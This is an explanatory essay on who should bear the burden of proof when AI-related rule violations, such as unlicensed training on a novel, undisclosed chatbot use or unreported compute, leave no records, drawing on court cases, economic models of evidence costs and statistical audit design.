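# Who should bear the burden of proof when AI rule violations leave no evidence

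## What a burden of proof decides when evidence is missing

A burden of proof is a rule about who loses when a disputed fact stays in doubt. Courts, tribunals and regulators need such rules because they must decide even when nobody can establish what happened. The need is acute with artificial intelligence (AI) because people can break several AI rules without leaving evidence that an outsider could find. A company can copy a book into its model's training data, a student can hand in a chatbot's essay as her own, and a developer can train a model that exceeds a legal size limit without reporting it.

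A novelist asks a chatbot about her third novel, which sold modestly, and the chatbot recounts a minor subplot in detail. She suspects that the developer trained it on the full text without a licence. The developer answers that it gathered text from the open web in bulk, that it kept no list of titles, and that the subplot could have come from a reader's blog. This example assumes that training on the book without a licence would be unlawful, so the only open question is whether it happened. Neither side has a record, and after hearing both, the judge cannot tell whether the developer trained on the book.

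The novelist loses if she has to prove that the developer used her book, but wins on the same evidence if the developer has to prove that it did not. Lord Hoffmann explained why in the House of Lords' *In re B (Children)* (2008), a British case about taking children into care. A court must treat a disputed fact as either true or false, and if the judge remains in doubt, the burden of proof determines which. So if the novelist has the burden and fails to meet it, the court treats the developer as not having used her book, rather than finding that it might have.

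An American dispute came close to being an experiment on this. The parents of Brian Schaffer, a Maryland boy with learning disabilities, thought his school district's education plan for him was inadequate and wanted the district to pay for a private school. An administrative law judge heard three days of evidence, considered the case close, placed the burden on the parents and ruled for the district. After a federal court moved the burden to the district, the same judge reconsidered the case, found the evidence exactly balanced and ruled for the parents. The dispute ended in *Schaffer v. Weast* (2005), when a majority of the U.S. Supreme Court put the burden back on the parents.

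The justices in that case also thought such ties very rare. Justice Breyer pointed out that parties ordinarily bring plenty of evidence; the Schaffer hearing had ten witnesses and more than fifty exhibits. That is a good reason to think that burdens seldom decide ordinary lawsuits, but it applies less to the novelist, whose only evidence is one conversation with a chatbot.

### The terms, applied to the novelist

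Lawyers long used "burden of proof" for two different duties, and the U.S. Supreme Court's *Director, Office of Workers' Compensation Programs v. Greenwich Collieries* (1994) traces more than a century of complaints about the confusion. The burden of production is the duty to bring some evidence on a point or lose on it. The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince the decision-maker, and the party bearing it loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. The novelist faces the burden of production first. Unless she brings some evidence, such as the chatbot's account of the subplot, the judge can end the case before the developer has to answer. The burden of persuasion matters once all the evidence is in.

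The two duties can fall on different parties. In US federal criminal trials, as the textbook *Understanding Evidence* (2018) explains, a defendant who claims self-defence must present some evidence of it, but the prosecution then carries the burden of persuasion.

The standard of proof is a separate matter. It sets how sure the decision-maker must be. *Economics of Evidence and Proof* (Parker, 2007) describes a range of standards from a preponderance of the evidence, meaning more likely than not, up to "beyond a reasonable doubt". The standard determines how much the burden of persuasion affects the outcome. To see why, let *p* be the judge's probability that the developer used the book, and let *s* be the standard.

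- With the burden on the novelist, she wins only if *p* is greater than *s*.
- With the burden on the developer, she wins unless 1 − *p* is greater than *s*, that is, unless *p* is less than 1 − *s*.

At a standard of 0.5, the two rules give different results only when *p* is exactly 0.5. At a stricter standard, say 0.75, they differ whenever *p* is between 0.25 and 0.75. Judges don't compute *p*, though, and a judge who has seen almost no evidence may have no probability in mind, only a sense that neither side has proved anything. So even at a standard of 0.5, the burden probably decides more cases than the arithmetic implies, and these will tend to be the cases with the least evidence.

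Under a rebuttable presumption, once a party shows one fact, the court treats a second fact as established until the opponent disproves it. In *Greenwich Collieries*, Andrew Ondecko, who had mined coal for 31 years, claimed benefits for black lung disease. The regulations presumed that a miner who had the disease and had worked at least ten years in the mines had caught it there, so Ondecko did not have to prove that the dust in his lungs came from his job. He still had to show the disease and the ten years, a limited first step called a threshold showing. In the novelist's case, a legislature might accept a chatbot's knowledge of details found only in her book as a threshold showing, and presume from it that the developer used the text.

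How much this would help her depends on what the developer must do to rebut it. In US federal courts, Rule 301 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, *Presumptions in Civil Cases Generally*, shifts only the burden of production unless a statute or another rule provides otherwise. The Idaho Rules of Evidence contain a rule with the same title and nearly the same wording, which specifies that the developer would need enough evidence for reasonable minds to conclude that the presumed fact is false. An engineer's testimony that the company filtered out websites known for pirated books might well suffice. The presumption would then drop away, and the novelist would again have to persuade a judge with one subplot. Some other legal systems have stronger presumptions. Florida recognises a kind that also shifts the burden of persuasion, and *Fed. R. Evid. 301*, a guide by the law firm Phillips, Hunt &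 Walker, warns trial lawyers about this difference from the federal rule. Under that kind, the engineer's general account of filtering would have to convince the judge that this particular novel never slipped through, which it probably wouldn't. Two bills that both promise authors "a presumption of use" could therefore produce opposite results in her case.

An adverse inference is a conclusion a court draws against a party because it lost, destroyed or withheld evidence. If the developer had kept a list of titles and deleted it the week after the novelist's lawyer wrote, the judge might infer that her book was on it. The inference would count as evidence for her, but it would not shift the burden of proof. It also requires that the developer lost, destroyed or withheld something, which a developer that never made a list has not done.

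### Four situations behind "no evidence"

The reply "we have no record" can mean that a record was never made or that it no longer exists, and an outsider often cannot tell which. The defendants in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Campbell v. United States* (1961) had this problem. At their trial for bank robbery, a customer who had been in the bank testified that an FBI agent had written down his account and, he thought, given it back to him to read and sign. By statute the defence could demand such a statement for use in cross-examination. The prosecutor said he had no such paper. He had a typed report of the interview, but did not know whether the agent's notes "ever existed". By the next morning the government was saying that the notes no longer existed.

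The agent might never have made the paper the witness described, or someone might have destroyed it. The government might still have had it, since the typed report could have been a copy. Or the typed report may have been the only record, and it was ambiguous, because when the judge showed it to the witness, he said it was not written up "just the way the story is". This mattered because the report recorded him as unable to describe one of the robbers, but in court he had positively identified a defendant.

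The novelist can be in any of these positions, and a remedy that works in one may be useless in another. If the developer holds a list of titles, the novelist needs disclosure (called discovery in the United States), in which a court orders the developer to hand over evidence. If the developer destroyed the list, disclosure won't produce it and she needs an adverse inference, on which there is extensive case law. If the evidence is ambiguous, as the recounted subplot is, she needs experts and a standard of proof she can meet. If nobody ever made a list, none of these will help, and the burden of persuasion alone decides the outcome unless an earlier rule required the developer to keep a record.

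The three AI violations fall into these situations in different proportions.

Misuse of training data can produce all four. The developer normally holds any records, but it may have collected text without noting titles or discarded the raw files after training. The evidence an outsider can gather from the finished model is mostly ambiguous, such as a suggestive answer or the score from a membership inference test, which uses statistics to assess whether a given text was in the training data.

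Undisclosed AI use often leaves no record that the accuser can see. For example, a student may retype a chatbot's answer. The chatbot's operator may have a log of the conversation, but the operator is not a party to the dispute between the student and the university. The university has only the essay and perhaps a detection program's score, which is again ambiguous evidence.

Failing to report that a model has crossed a compute threshold is the violation most likely to leave records that only one side holds. A compute threshold triggers a legal duty once a developer has used more than a set number of arithmetic operations to train a model. Computation on that scale takes machines, electricity and money, and the developer and its suppliers keep the records of all three, which makes a violation hard for the regulator to prove. It can also be unclear which operations count towards the total.

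### The possible rules, from mildest to most severe

A legislature or court has four basic options for deciding who bears the risk of missing evidence. The table lists them in order of severity towards the accused.

| Rule | What the novelist must show | What the developer must do | Result if neither side has anything more |
|---|---|---|---|
| The accuser proves everything | That the developer more likely than not used her book | Nothing, until she has brought evidence | The developer wins |
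| The accused must produce evidence | A threshold fact, such as the chatbot's knowledge of the subplot | Bring evidence from which a reasonable person could find that it did not use the book | The novelist wins |
| The accused must persuade | The same threshold fact, or nothing at all | Convince the judge that it did not use the book | The novelist wins |
| Liability without regard to the disputed fact | That she belongs to the class the rule protects | Pay, whether or not it used the book | The novelist wins |

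A duty to produce evidence and a duty to persuade look alike in the last column, but their results can differ once the developer has even a little evidence. The engineer's testimony about filtering can defeat the novelist's claim under a duty to produce, but will usually fail under a duty to persuade. A duty to produce therefore works best where the accused holds a record, because staying silent risks losing the case. Where no record exists, the duty may yield only a statement of company policy.

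When the developer has the duty to persuade, an innocent developer without records loses just as a guilty one does. Leaving everything to the accuser lets a guilty developer without records win as easily as an innocent one, and it gives any developer that doubts its own conduct a reason not to keep records. Every one of these rules, including the mildest, determines who suffers when records are missing.

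A legislature can avoid the need to prove a disputed fact by imposing liability that doesn't depend on it. It could charge every developer a levy and share the money among authors, so that no one would need to establish whose books were used. Or it could fine a developer for failing to keep a list of the books it used, whatever the list would have contained. The drawback of liability of this kind is that some developers would pay for books they never used. It also differs from strict liability, under which the claimant need not prove that the defendant was careless but must still prove what the defendant did.

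### Reasons for placing the burden on one side

Usually, whoever asks a court to change things must justify the change. In *Schaffer*, the U.S. Supreme Court called this the ordinary default rule and relied on it because the special education statute did not mention the burden. There are exceptions, and a defendant may have to prove a defence or an exemption, but the Court described decisions that put the whole burden of persuasion on the defendant from the outset as "extremely rare". *Greenwich Collieries* shows how firmly the default can hold. The Department of Labor had for years ruled for sick and injured workers when the evidence was evenly balanced, as its judge had found it was on Ondecko's disability. The Court struck the practice down because a general statute on agency procedure put the burden on whoever sought the order.

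The novelist loses under the default because it puts the burden on the party seeking something, and the novelist is the one suing. The majority in *Schaffer* noted that a school district would bear the burden if it challenged a plan. If a law made developers apply for permission before releasing a model, they would be the party seeking something, and the same default would require them to prove their case.

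The reason people most often give against the default is access to evidence, and its best-known wording comes from *Campbell*. The trial judge had told the defendants to call the FBI agent as their own witness if they thought he would help. The U.S. Supreme Court held that this was a mistake because the government employed the agent and knew what his report contained, while the defence would have to question him without that knowledge. The Court added that fairness does not ordinarily require a litigant to establish "facts peculiarly within the knowledge of his adversary".

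Advocates of shifting the burden in AI cases can easily read too much into that sentence. The Court was deciding who had to bring the agent to the hearing, and it said that the hearing was not a contest governed by burdens of proof or persuasion. The defendants had already made a threshold showing by cross-examining the customer. They won a fresh inquiry into the missing statement, with a new trial only if that inquiry was decided in their favor.

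*Schaffer* narrowed the principle further. The parents argued that the district knew far more than they did about what its schools could provide. The majority thought this their most plausible argument but rejected it, quoting an 1832 decision that the rule about an adversary's knowledge is "far from being universal". Congress had instead addressed the imbalance by giving parents the right to see the school's records, to obtain an independent evaluation at public expense in some circumstances, and to recover their lawyers' fees if they won. Justice Ginsburg, dissenting, thought the district's better access to information still mattered, as did its duty to provide a suitable plan.

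The majority's reasoning suits the case where the developer holds a list, because giving the novelist that list reduces the need to shift the burden. It helps little when no list exists. Strictly, the principle in *Campbell* doesn't help either, because a fact that nobody recorded is not within the developer's knowledge. An argument for shifting the burden then has to rest on the developer having been able to make the record easily, when the novelist could not have made it at all. The access argument can also put the burden on people its advocates did not have in mind. A student accused of using a chatbot knows better than anyone whether she did, so if knowledge determined who bears the burden, she would have to prove her innocence to the university.

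Another consideration is probability, which *Understanding Evidence* describes as a rough estimate of how the world works. Its example is that most people are sane, so a defendant who pleads insanity must bring evidence of it. If most developers had trained on large collections of pirated novels, it would make sense to presume that a given developer had trained on a widely pirated novel. The same reasoning would not help an author whose only copies were in a drawer.

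That leaves policy, which covers both the mistakes a society would rather make and the behaviour it wants to encourage. Federal law requires a defendant to prove insanity by clear and convincing evidence but requires the prosecution to disprove a claim of self-defence, and the textbook attributes the difference to disfavour towards the insanity defence. Economists have tried to be more systematic, with formulas that weigh the harm from wrong decisions against the expense of producing evidence. On behaviour, Ginsburg's dissent noted that the school district offered Brian Schaffer a programme that met his needs only after a court had told it that it would bear the burden. The majority said only that the offer came "around the same time" as that ruling, and a single case cannot establish the cause. But if Ginsburg was right, bearing the burden changed what the district did before anyone weighed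 the evidence again.

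## What economic and statistical models say about placing the burden

Economists judge a burden of proof by how much the parties spend on evidence, how often courts decide wrongly, and how people behave before any dispute begins. Their models lead to conflicting recommendations, and much of the conflict comes from different assumptions about whether evidence exists and who could have created it. Both points are in doubt when someone breaks an AI rule without leaving evidence.

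### Comparing the costs of proof

Hay and Spier (1997), in *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation*, focus on the cost of evidence. By "burden of proof" they mean the burden of production. They assume that the court wants to decide correctly at the lowest cost. They also assume that a single body of evidence settles whether the violation occurred, that both parties can obtain it and already know what it shows, and that presenting it costs less than losing the case.

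Suppose the novelist has the burden of proof. If the evidence shows that the developer used her book, she pays to present it, because otherwise she loses. If it shows that the developer did not use her book, she presents nothing. The developer presents nothing in either case, because it wins without presenting favourable evidence and has no reason to volunteer unfavourable evidence. So the parties spend money only if the violation occurred. If the developer has the burden instead, the roles reverse, and the parties spend money only if the violation did not occur.

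Let *p* be the probability that the developer used the book, *N* the novelist's cost of proving that it did, and *D* the developer's cost of proving that it did not.

- With the burden on the novelist, the expected cost is *p* × *N*.
- With the burden on the developer, the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *D*.

She should therefore bear the burden when *p* × *N* is less than (1 − *p*) × *D*.

Suppose *p* is 0.3 and the novelist's cost is 200,000 dollars, mostly for lawyers and experts to search the developer's files. Hay and Spier count the expense of disclosure as part of the cost of proof. If the developer logged its training data, it might be able to spend 10,000 dollars to prove that it never used the book. The comparison is then 60,000 against 7,000, so the developer should bear the burden. Now suppose the developer kept no logs and would have to spend 2,000,000 dollars reconstructing its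 data from backups, old code and employees' memories. The comparison is then 60,000 against 1,400,000, so the novelist should bear the burden.

A developer can therefore improve its legal position by keeping no logs. A badly organised archive might also be enough, because on these numbers the burden moves to the novelist once the developer's cost of proof passes about 86,000 dollars.

The formula's assumptions are also less plausible in the case without logs. A developer facing a claim over one modestly selling novel would rather pay the author than spend 2,000,000 proving its innocence, and the author might well give up before spending 200,000. Neither would then present evidence, so the burden alone would decide the case. If no proof exists at any price, both costs are infinite and the formula does not determine who should bear the burden.

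Another weak point is that *p* is hard to estimate. Hay and Spier derive it from how common violations are and how strongly the initial evidence points to one. Suppose developers trained chatbots on one in ten comparable novels without a licence, and a chatbot is four times as likely to know the subplot if it was trained on the book. Then *p* is 4/13, or about 0.31. But nobody has a reliable figure for how common a violation is when it usually leaves no trace, so a court would have to guess the one-in-ten figure and perhaps the fourfold one too.

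The same reasoning explains why claimants ordinarily bear the burden. Hay and Spier give an example in which people obey the law 90 per cent of the time and proof costs the claimant 1.5 times what it costs the defendant. The claimant should then bear the burden unless the initial evidence is at least six times as likely after a violation as without one. A surgical instrument left inside a patient probably meets that test, but a failed operation alone does not. The subplot would not meet it either, because it is only four times as likely after a violation as without one.

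In a separate article, *Allocating the Burden of Proof* (1997), Hay asked why claimants should ever bear the burden. Someone who knows that her claim is false gains nothing from a trial that will expose it. The claims that reach court should therefore be true, and making claimants prove them would waste money. The argument works only if claimants know whether they are right and the parties cannot settle. The novelist doesn't know, so she might sue in good faith and be wrong. A less scrupulous author might sue because an innocent developer without logs would pay something to avoid the cost of proving its innocence. Sanchirico, in *The Burden of Proof*, adds that a claimant can start an expensive process without initially bearing all its costs, which gives society a reason for some check on who sues.

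### When keeping records is a choice

Hay and Spier take the costs of proof as given, although the developer partly determined them when it decided what to record. In *Liability for Uncertainty*, Porat and Stein (1997) argue that anyone who negligently makes a case harder to prove has inflicted a separate harm, which they call evidential damage. They propose that the person responsible either compensate for that damage or, if they are a party to the case, bear the burden of persuasion.

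Compensation would depend on how far the settlement value of the case had fallen. Suppose the novelist's claim is worth 100,000 dollars if she can prove it, and the developer has lost a list of titles that would have settled the matter. At *p* = 0.3, and ignoring legal fees, her claim was worth about 30,000 while the list existed. If she now has a one in twenty chance of winning, her claim is worth 5,000, and the developer owes her the 25,000 difference. Shifting the burden of persuasion is harsher, because a developer that cannot disprove the claim pays the full 100,000. Either remedy removes at least part of the developer's gain from losing the list.

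This reasoning applies less clearly to a list that nobody made. Porat and Stein insist that evidential damage doesn't require physically destroying anything. But their case for liability rests partly on the claimant's entitlement to the information, and they also hold that preventing the damage should never cost more than the damage itself. The cost of an inventory of everything a developer collects from the web should be compared with the combined losses of every author with a claim, not just one novelist's 25,000 dollars, because the same inventory would serve them all. A legislature can also settle the matter in advance by requiring the record, as wage law does for hours worked.

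Parisi, Pi and Guerra (2022), in *Access to Evidence in Private International Law*, study the decision to create evidence. Their example is a driver who can buy a dashboard camera for $1,000 and may later face a $10,000 claim for causing an accident. The camera's value to him depends on whether the law presumes him careful or careless, and on whether his opponent can demand the recording.

If the law presumes care, the camera reduces a careful driver's chance of losing from 20 to 10 per cent, which is worth 1,000 dollars to him. If the victim can demand the recording, the camera raises a careless driver's chance of losing from 40 to 80 per cent, which costs him 4,000 dollars on top of the camera's price. If the law presumes carelessness, the camera is worth more to a careful driver, because it reduces his chance of losing from 50 to 20 per cent. It also hurts a careless driver less, raising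 his chance of losing only from 70 to 90 per cent, since he would probably have lost anyway.

| The law presumes the driver was | Can the victim demand the recording? | Gain if careful | Price plus any loss if careless | Result according to Parisi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Yes | 1,000 | 5,000 | No camera |
| Careful | No | 1,000 | 1,000 | Indifferent |
| Careless | Yes | 3,000 | 3,000 | Indifferent |
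| Careless | No | 3,000 | 1,000 | Camera |

Parisi and colleagues make a slip in this arithmetic. They assume that the driver is equally likely to have been careful or careless, but they don't halve the gains and losses to reflect it. With the halving, the driver declines to buy a camera in both cases that were ties, and buys one only in the last row. The ranking of the rules stays the same, but where disclosure is as broad as it is in the United States, shifting the burden may not be enough to make people keep records.

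*Investing in Private Evidence* (Guerra and Parisi, 2022) offers some real-world support. It cites a study by Miller and Tucker suggesting that hospitals cut back on electronic medical records in American states that adopted rules for disclosing electronic documents. That is worrying for training logs, because the hospitals cut back even though medical records are plainly useful outside lawsuits. Guerra and Parisi also report that every insurer in Italy gives discounts for dashboard cameras and that no American insurer does, which they attribute to narrower disclosure in Europe. This evidence is weaker, since insurance markets differ in many other ways.

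The proposed solution is to let people keep their recordings private, so that more people make them. The same rule would let the developer withhold the list that the novelist needs to see. But if the developer had the burden of proof, it would lose by withholding a damaging list, so she would gain less from a right to demand it. She would still need a way to check that a list produced in the developer's favour was genuine and complete.

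Developers can also object that they would have to prove a negative. Parisi and Frezza, in *Burdens of Proof in Establishing Negligence* (2023), accept that this can be nearly impossible. A signed document shows that someone made a contract, but showing that the person never signed one could require an endless search. They think the objection has less force where people can record what they do, and would put the burden on the "cheapest evidence producer", the party better placed to supply truthful evidence. Their point applies to proving that a novel is absent from a training set, which requires a search if the record is complete but may be hopeless if there is no such record.

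That test gives a better answer in the novelist's case if a court asks who could have produced the evidence most cheaply at the time of training. The court would then count what the developer would have spent on proof if it had kept logs, plus a share of the cost of keeping them. If that share is small, the comparison stays close to 60,000 against 7,000, and the developer keeps the burden whether or not it kept logs. The parties would then argue mainly about the cost of logging, which developers know far more about than courts do.

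### Why the models disagree about conduct

In Hay and Spier's basic model, the placement of the burden of proof does not change how a defendant behaves. A careless defendant loses whoever has the burden, because both sides can obtain the evidence of his carelessness, and a careful defendant wins. A defendant therefore takes care in either case, as long as the law demands only worthwhile precautions. Hay and Spier do not claim that this holds in real courts, and Justice Ginsburg suspected in *Schaffer* that bearing the burden had changed the school district's behaviour.

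Guerra, Luppi and Parisi (2022), in *Do presumptions of negligence incentivize optimal precautions?*, show that the incentive to take precautions can fail when a party may be right but unable to prove it. To put numbers on their model, suppose a precaution costs 10,000 dollars and cuts the chance of a 100,000-dollar accident from 30 to 10 per cent. If victims can always prove carelessness, an injurer who skips the precaution pays 30,000 dollars in damages on average, so he takes it. If victims fail to prove carelessness four times in five, he pays only 6,000 dollars on average, so he skips it.

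If the injurer bears the burden instead, he has a reason to take care even when presenting evidence costs him 5,000 dollars and a careful injurer fails to prove his care four times in five. Being careful then costs him 18,500 dollars on average, counting the precaution, the evidence and the cases he wrongly loses, while being careless still costs 30,000. As proof gets harder, putting the burden on victims approaches no liability at all, while putting it on injurers approaches liability for every accident. Guerra and colleagues add the condition that missing evidence must cause more errors than false evidence does. If injurers could easily fake proof of care, the presumption against them could weaken the rule instead.

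Sanchirico (2008), in *A Primary Activity Approach to Proof Burdens*, reaches the opposite conclusion. He also treats litigation as a way of influencing conduct, but finds that a dispute over one party's conduct influences that conduct most when the other party has the burden. He points out that much existing law fits this finding. For example, an accident victim must prove the defendant's negligence, but the defendant typically has to prove that the victim was careless too. On this view, the novelist should have the burden because the law is trying to influence the developer.

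A developer's incentive to leave the book out is the amount by which using it raises the developer's chance of having to pay. That amount depends on whose evidence better separates the guilty from the innocent. The figures below are invented to show how it can change.

| Records | Who has the burden | Chance of paying if it used the book | Chance of paying if it did not | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
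| Good logs | Novelist | 40% | 5% | 35 points |
| Good logs | Developer | 80% | 10% | 70 points |
| No logs | Novelist | 15% | 5% | 10 points |
| No logs | Developer | 95% | 90% | 5 points |

With good logs, the developer's evidence shows whether it used the book more reliably than the novelist's does, and putting the burden on the developer doubles its incentive to leave the book out. Without logs, nearly every developer that bears the burden loses, so obeying the law hardly helps. Putting the burden on the novelist then gives developers a larger incentive to obey, even though the novelist's evidence is weak. This problem doesn't arise in the accident model of Guerra and colleagues, because a careful driver has fewer accidents and therefore faces fewer claims, even if he can never prove his care. But a developer that leaves the novel out may face the same claim as one that used it, since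 its chatbot could have picked up the subplot from a reader's blog.

The lower half of the table assumes the logs are already missing. A developer that knows before training that it will bear the burden can choose which records to keep as well as which data to use. If it keeps logs and leaves the book out, it has a 10 per cent chance of having to pay, compared with 95 per cent if it does neither. If the novelist bears the burden, those chances are 5 and 15 per cent. Shifting the burden to developers can therefore be a powerful incentive to do both when they train future models. For a model already trained without logs, the shift cannot change what the developer did and mostly moves money from developers to authors.

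*Preponderance of Evidence* is a theoretical paper about accidents where the evidence is imperfect and held by the parties. It concludes that the "more likely than not" standard of proof, combined with ordinary rules on which evidence a court may hear, gives people the greatest possible incentive to take care. Leaving aside litigation costs, the best placement of the burden follows from the same principle. In the novelist's case, this probably means asking whether the developer is more likely to stay silent if it used the book than if it didn't, and silence is suspicious only if the developer has logs.

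### Deterring violations without chilling lawful work

Shifting the burden also affects developers that never intended to break the rule. *Burden of Proof* (Kaplow, 2012) describes a trade-off in which the prospect of liability deters harmful conduct, but the prospect of mistaken liability discourages, or "chills," lawful conduct that resembles it. For instance, a firm may avoid an honest price cut for fear that a court applying competition law will mistake it for an attempt to destroy a rival. A developer worried about a claim like the novelist's might stop training on book reviews, even though this training is lawful, because reviews teach a chatbot about plots.

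Kaplow analyzes how strong the evidence against the accused must be and leaves aside who has to produce it. But the trade-off also applies to that question, because requiring a developer to prove its innocence has much the same effect as accepting very weak evidence of guilt.

Suppose a regulator examines 10 per cent of developers and can impose a fine of 1,000,000 dollars. At the current standard of proof, it fines 80 per cent of the violators it examines and 20 per cent of the innocent developers. The expected fine is then 80,000 dollars for a violator and 20,000 for an innocent developer. If the regulator accepts weaker evidence, it might fine 95 per cent of the violators it examines and 50 per cent of the innocent developers. This would raise the expected fine by 15,000 dollars for a violator and by 30,000 for an innocent developer.

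The regulator could achieve the same extra deterrence at the old standard by examining just under 12 per cent of developers. An innocent developer would then expect to pay 23,750 instead of 50,000. More examinations cost public money. Innocent developers bear the cost of weaker proof, including any lawful work they abandon, so it looks free.

The harm to lawful work also depends on how the authorities find suspects. *On the Optimal Burden of Proof* (Kaplow, 2012) compares three methods mathematically.

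- **Monitoring** means posting someone to watch for violations, as police patrols do. Lawful conduct comes under scrutiny along with the harmful kind. A regulator that kept watch on large data centres would be monitoring.
- **Investigation** begins when the authorities see that a violation has occurred and look for whoever did it, as after a car theft. Innocent people come under suspicion only because someone else broke the law, so deterring violations also protects the innocent and saves money on enforcement. These are reasons to investigate harder and to accept somewhat weaker proof.
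- **Auditing** means examining cases at random, as tax authorities do. It affects behaviour in the same way as monitoring, but its cost grows with the amount of activity, because catching the same share of violations among more cases takes more audits.

Untraceable violations can rarely be investigated in this sense, because nobody can see that anything has happened. That leaves monitoring and auditing, which expose more innocent people to mistakes. A university that runs every essay through an AI detector checks honest students as well as dishonest ones, so the detector's error rates determine how many honest students are wrongly flagged.

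Kaplow finds that raising the standard of proof can even increase the number of innocent people punished. When rules are enforced through investigation, a higher standard deters fewer violations. More violations lead to more investigations, which bring more innocent people under suspicion. Each of them is less likely to be punished under the higher standard, but the increase in suspects may outweigh that.

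The trade-off becomes sharper when detection is unlikely. In 1968 the economist Gary Becker set out reasoning that economists still use, in which a rational offender is deterred by the expected penalty, meaning the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. Suppose licences for a set of books would cost a developer $1,000,000 and the fine for using them without licences is $10,000,000. If anyone suspects the developer only 4 per cent of the time, and half of those suspicions lead to a fine, its chance of paying is 2 per cent and the expected fine is $200,000. Breaking the law therefore saves the developer $800,000 on average.

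The fine would have to reach 50,000,000 to remove the profit. Shifting the burden of proof would raise the chance of paying to only 4 per cent, and the expected fine to only 400,000, even if every accusation then succeeded. The burden of proof matters only after someone has made an accusation, so shifting it does not help with violations that nobody suspects.

Becker's argument favours very high fines, since a high fine can replace expensive detection. Kaplow finds that allowing for mistakes strengthens the case for them, provided that the standard of proof rises along with the fine. In the earlier example, the regulator could double the fine to 2,000,000 and demand evidence so strong that it fined only 40 per cent of the violators it examined and 4 per cent of the innocent. The expected penalty would stay at 80,000 for violators but fall from 20,000 to 8,000 for the innocent developer. This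 works only until the fine reaches a legal limit or exceeds what the developer can pay.

### The assumption an audit starts from

Statisticians also have to decide where to place the burden of proof when they design a test. They start with a default assumption, called the null hypothesis, and reject it only if the data would be very surprising if it were true. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, compare the null hypothesis to a legal presumption, with the burden of proof on whoever wants to overturn it. An auditor checking whether an AI system obeys a rule can start by assuming either that it does or that it doesn't.

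- **Presumed compliance.** The system passes unless the data show convincingly that it breaks the rule. The developer has no reason to volunteer data, because too little data means a pass.
- **Presumed non-compliance.** The system fails unless the data show convincingly that it obeys the rule. The developer of a compliant system wants the auditor to have enough data to see that.

Cen and Alur give the example of New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021, which requires independent bias audits of automated hiring tools. They say the law calls for "statistically significant" audits without specifying the null hypothesis. If an auditor presumes compliance, employers do best by releasing as little historical data as they can. Requiring significance doesn't fix this, because a test can reject its starting assumption but can't confirm it. An auditor who presumes fairness would get a significant result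 for a fair tool only in error, however much data the employer supplied.

Suppose a rule allows a hiring tool's selection rates for two groups of applicants to differ by at most 10 percentage points. An auditor examines 50 applicants from each group and finds a difference of 6 points. With selection rates near one half, the uncertainty around that figure is roughly 20 points either way, so the data are consistent with both compliance and violation. The tool passes if the auditor presumes compliance and fails if she presumes a violation.

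With 5,000 applicants from each group, the uncertainty shrinks to about 2 points. Under either presumption, the tool now passes if the measured difference is 6 points and fails if it is 14. If the auditor presumed non-compliance, an employer with a fair tool and plenty of records would therefore hand them over, while one with an unfair tool would withhold them and fail. Hay and Spier's defendant behaves the same way when he has the burden.

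The two tests also limit different errors. An auditor who presumes compliance can limit the false positive rate, the share of lawful systems that the test wrongly flags, to, say, 5 per cent. An auditor who presumes non-compliance can instead limit the share of unlawful systems that the test wrongly clears. This second limit does not protect the developer of a lawful system with few records, because that system may still fail the test almost every time.

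A 5 per cent limit also applies only to a single test, and Cen and Alur warn that errors accumulate when auditors run many. If 10,000 authors whose books a developer never used each ran a membership inference test with a 5 per cent false positive rate, about 500 would get a positive result. A law that accepted such a result as a threshold showing would presume that the developer had used the books in all 500 cases, and without logs the developer would have little evidence to rebut that presumption.

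Cen and Alur think that auditors should at least be able to ask a system questions of their choice and observe the answers. This may be enough for a hiring tool, because the rule concerns what the tool does. But the novelist's dispute is about what the developer did months or years earlier, and a chatbot's answers are ambiguous evidence of that, especially because it may be unable to recite a book its developer did use. If the starting assumption is that the developer used her novel, questioning the finished model may never produce enough evidence to reject that assumption.

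## Civil law when the defendant holds or has lost the evidence

Claimants faced the novelist's problem long before chatbots existed. Courts and legislatures have developed separate rules for evidence that a defendant withheld, destroyed or never created. Nearly all of these rules ease the claimant's burden only after she has shown something herself, and what she must show depends on why the evidence is missing.

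### Evidence the defendant withheld or destroyed

The oldest of these rules comes from *Armory v Delamirie*, decided by the Court of King's Bench in London in 1722. A chimney sweeper's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith's shop to learn what it was. The apprentice took out the stones while pretending to weigh the jewel, then told his master it came to three halfpence. The boy refused the money and asked for the jewel back, but the apprentice returned only the empty socket. When the boy sued the goldsmith, the court did not have the stones to value.

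Jewellers testified to the value of the finest stone that would fit the socket. The Chief Justice then told the jury to "presume the strongest against him" unless the goldsmith produced the jewel and showed that it was of lower quality, according to the report in Legal Action Group's *Desert island judgments*. The jury awarded the value of the best stones. English lawyers still rely on the case when a party has "lost" revealing evidence, and Regan (2015), in *Strange but true*, mentions disputes over phone hacking and professional negligence.

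The presumption was narrower than the Chief Justice's words suggest. The boy had the socket, and the jury evidently accepted that the apprentice had taken the stones. It had to presume only their value, which the size of the socket limited. The goldsmith could also have rebutted the presumption easily by producing the stones. *Armory* would help the novelist if she had proved that the developer copied her book and the developer then refused to reveal what it had earned from it. But she cannot yet show that the developer copied anything.

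American federal courts have a more detailed rule for lost electronic records, which would include a list of training texts. This rule, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, took its present form in December 2015. *Amended Rule 37(e)* (2017), an article in the law journal *Judicature*, explains that a court can act only if three conditions are met.

1. The party should have preserved the information because a lawsuit was under way or reasonably foreseeable.
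2. The party lost it by failing to take reasonable steps to preserve it.
3. Nobody can restore the information or replace it through further discovery.

If the loss harmed the other side, the court may order measures no greater than necessary to cure the harm. The party that lost the information must have acted with "intent to deprive" its opponent of it in the lawsuit before the court may presume that the information was unfavourable, tell a jury to presume so, or end the case in the opponent's favour.

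*Hoffer v. Tellone* (2025), decided by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, shows how hard intent is to prove. Richard Hoffer sued police officers for excessive force. He testified that an officer used a taser on him twice as he lay face down while others kicked and punched him. The officer testified that he first fired from about ten feet away, while Hoffer was still struggling with two colleagues. He said every use of the taser generated a video, but the first video "had somehow been overwritten". Hoffer's girlfriend had heard another officer, who was holding a USB drive, say that it showed everything the police had done and nothing Hoffer had done.

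The trial judge refused to tell the jury that it could infer anything from the missing video. He was not convinced that a first video had ever existed, since the taser's log recorded only one use during the arrest and the officers had openly admitted to two. The jury found for the officers, and the appeals court upheld the judge's decision. It held that Hoffer had to prove intent, not just negligence, though only on the ordinary civil standard of more likely than not. A claimant like Hoffer therefore has to prove the other side's disputed motives before the court will help him prove his original claim.

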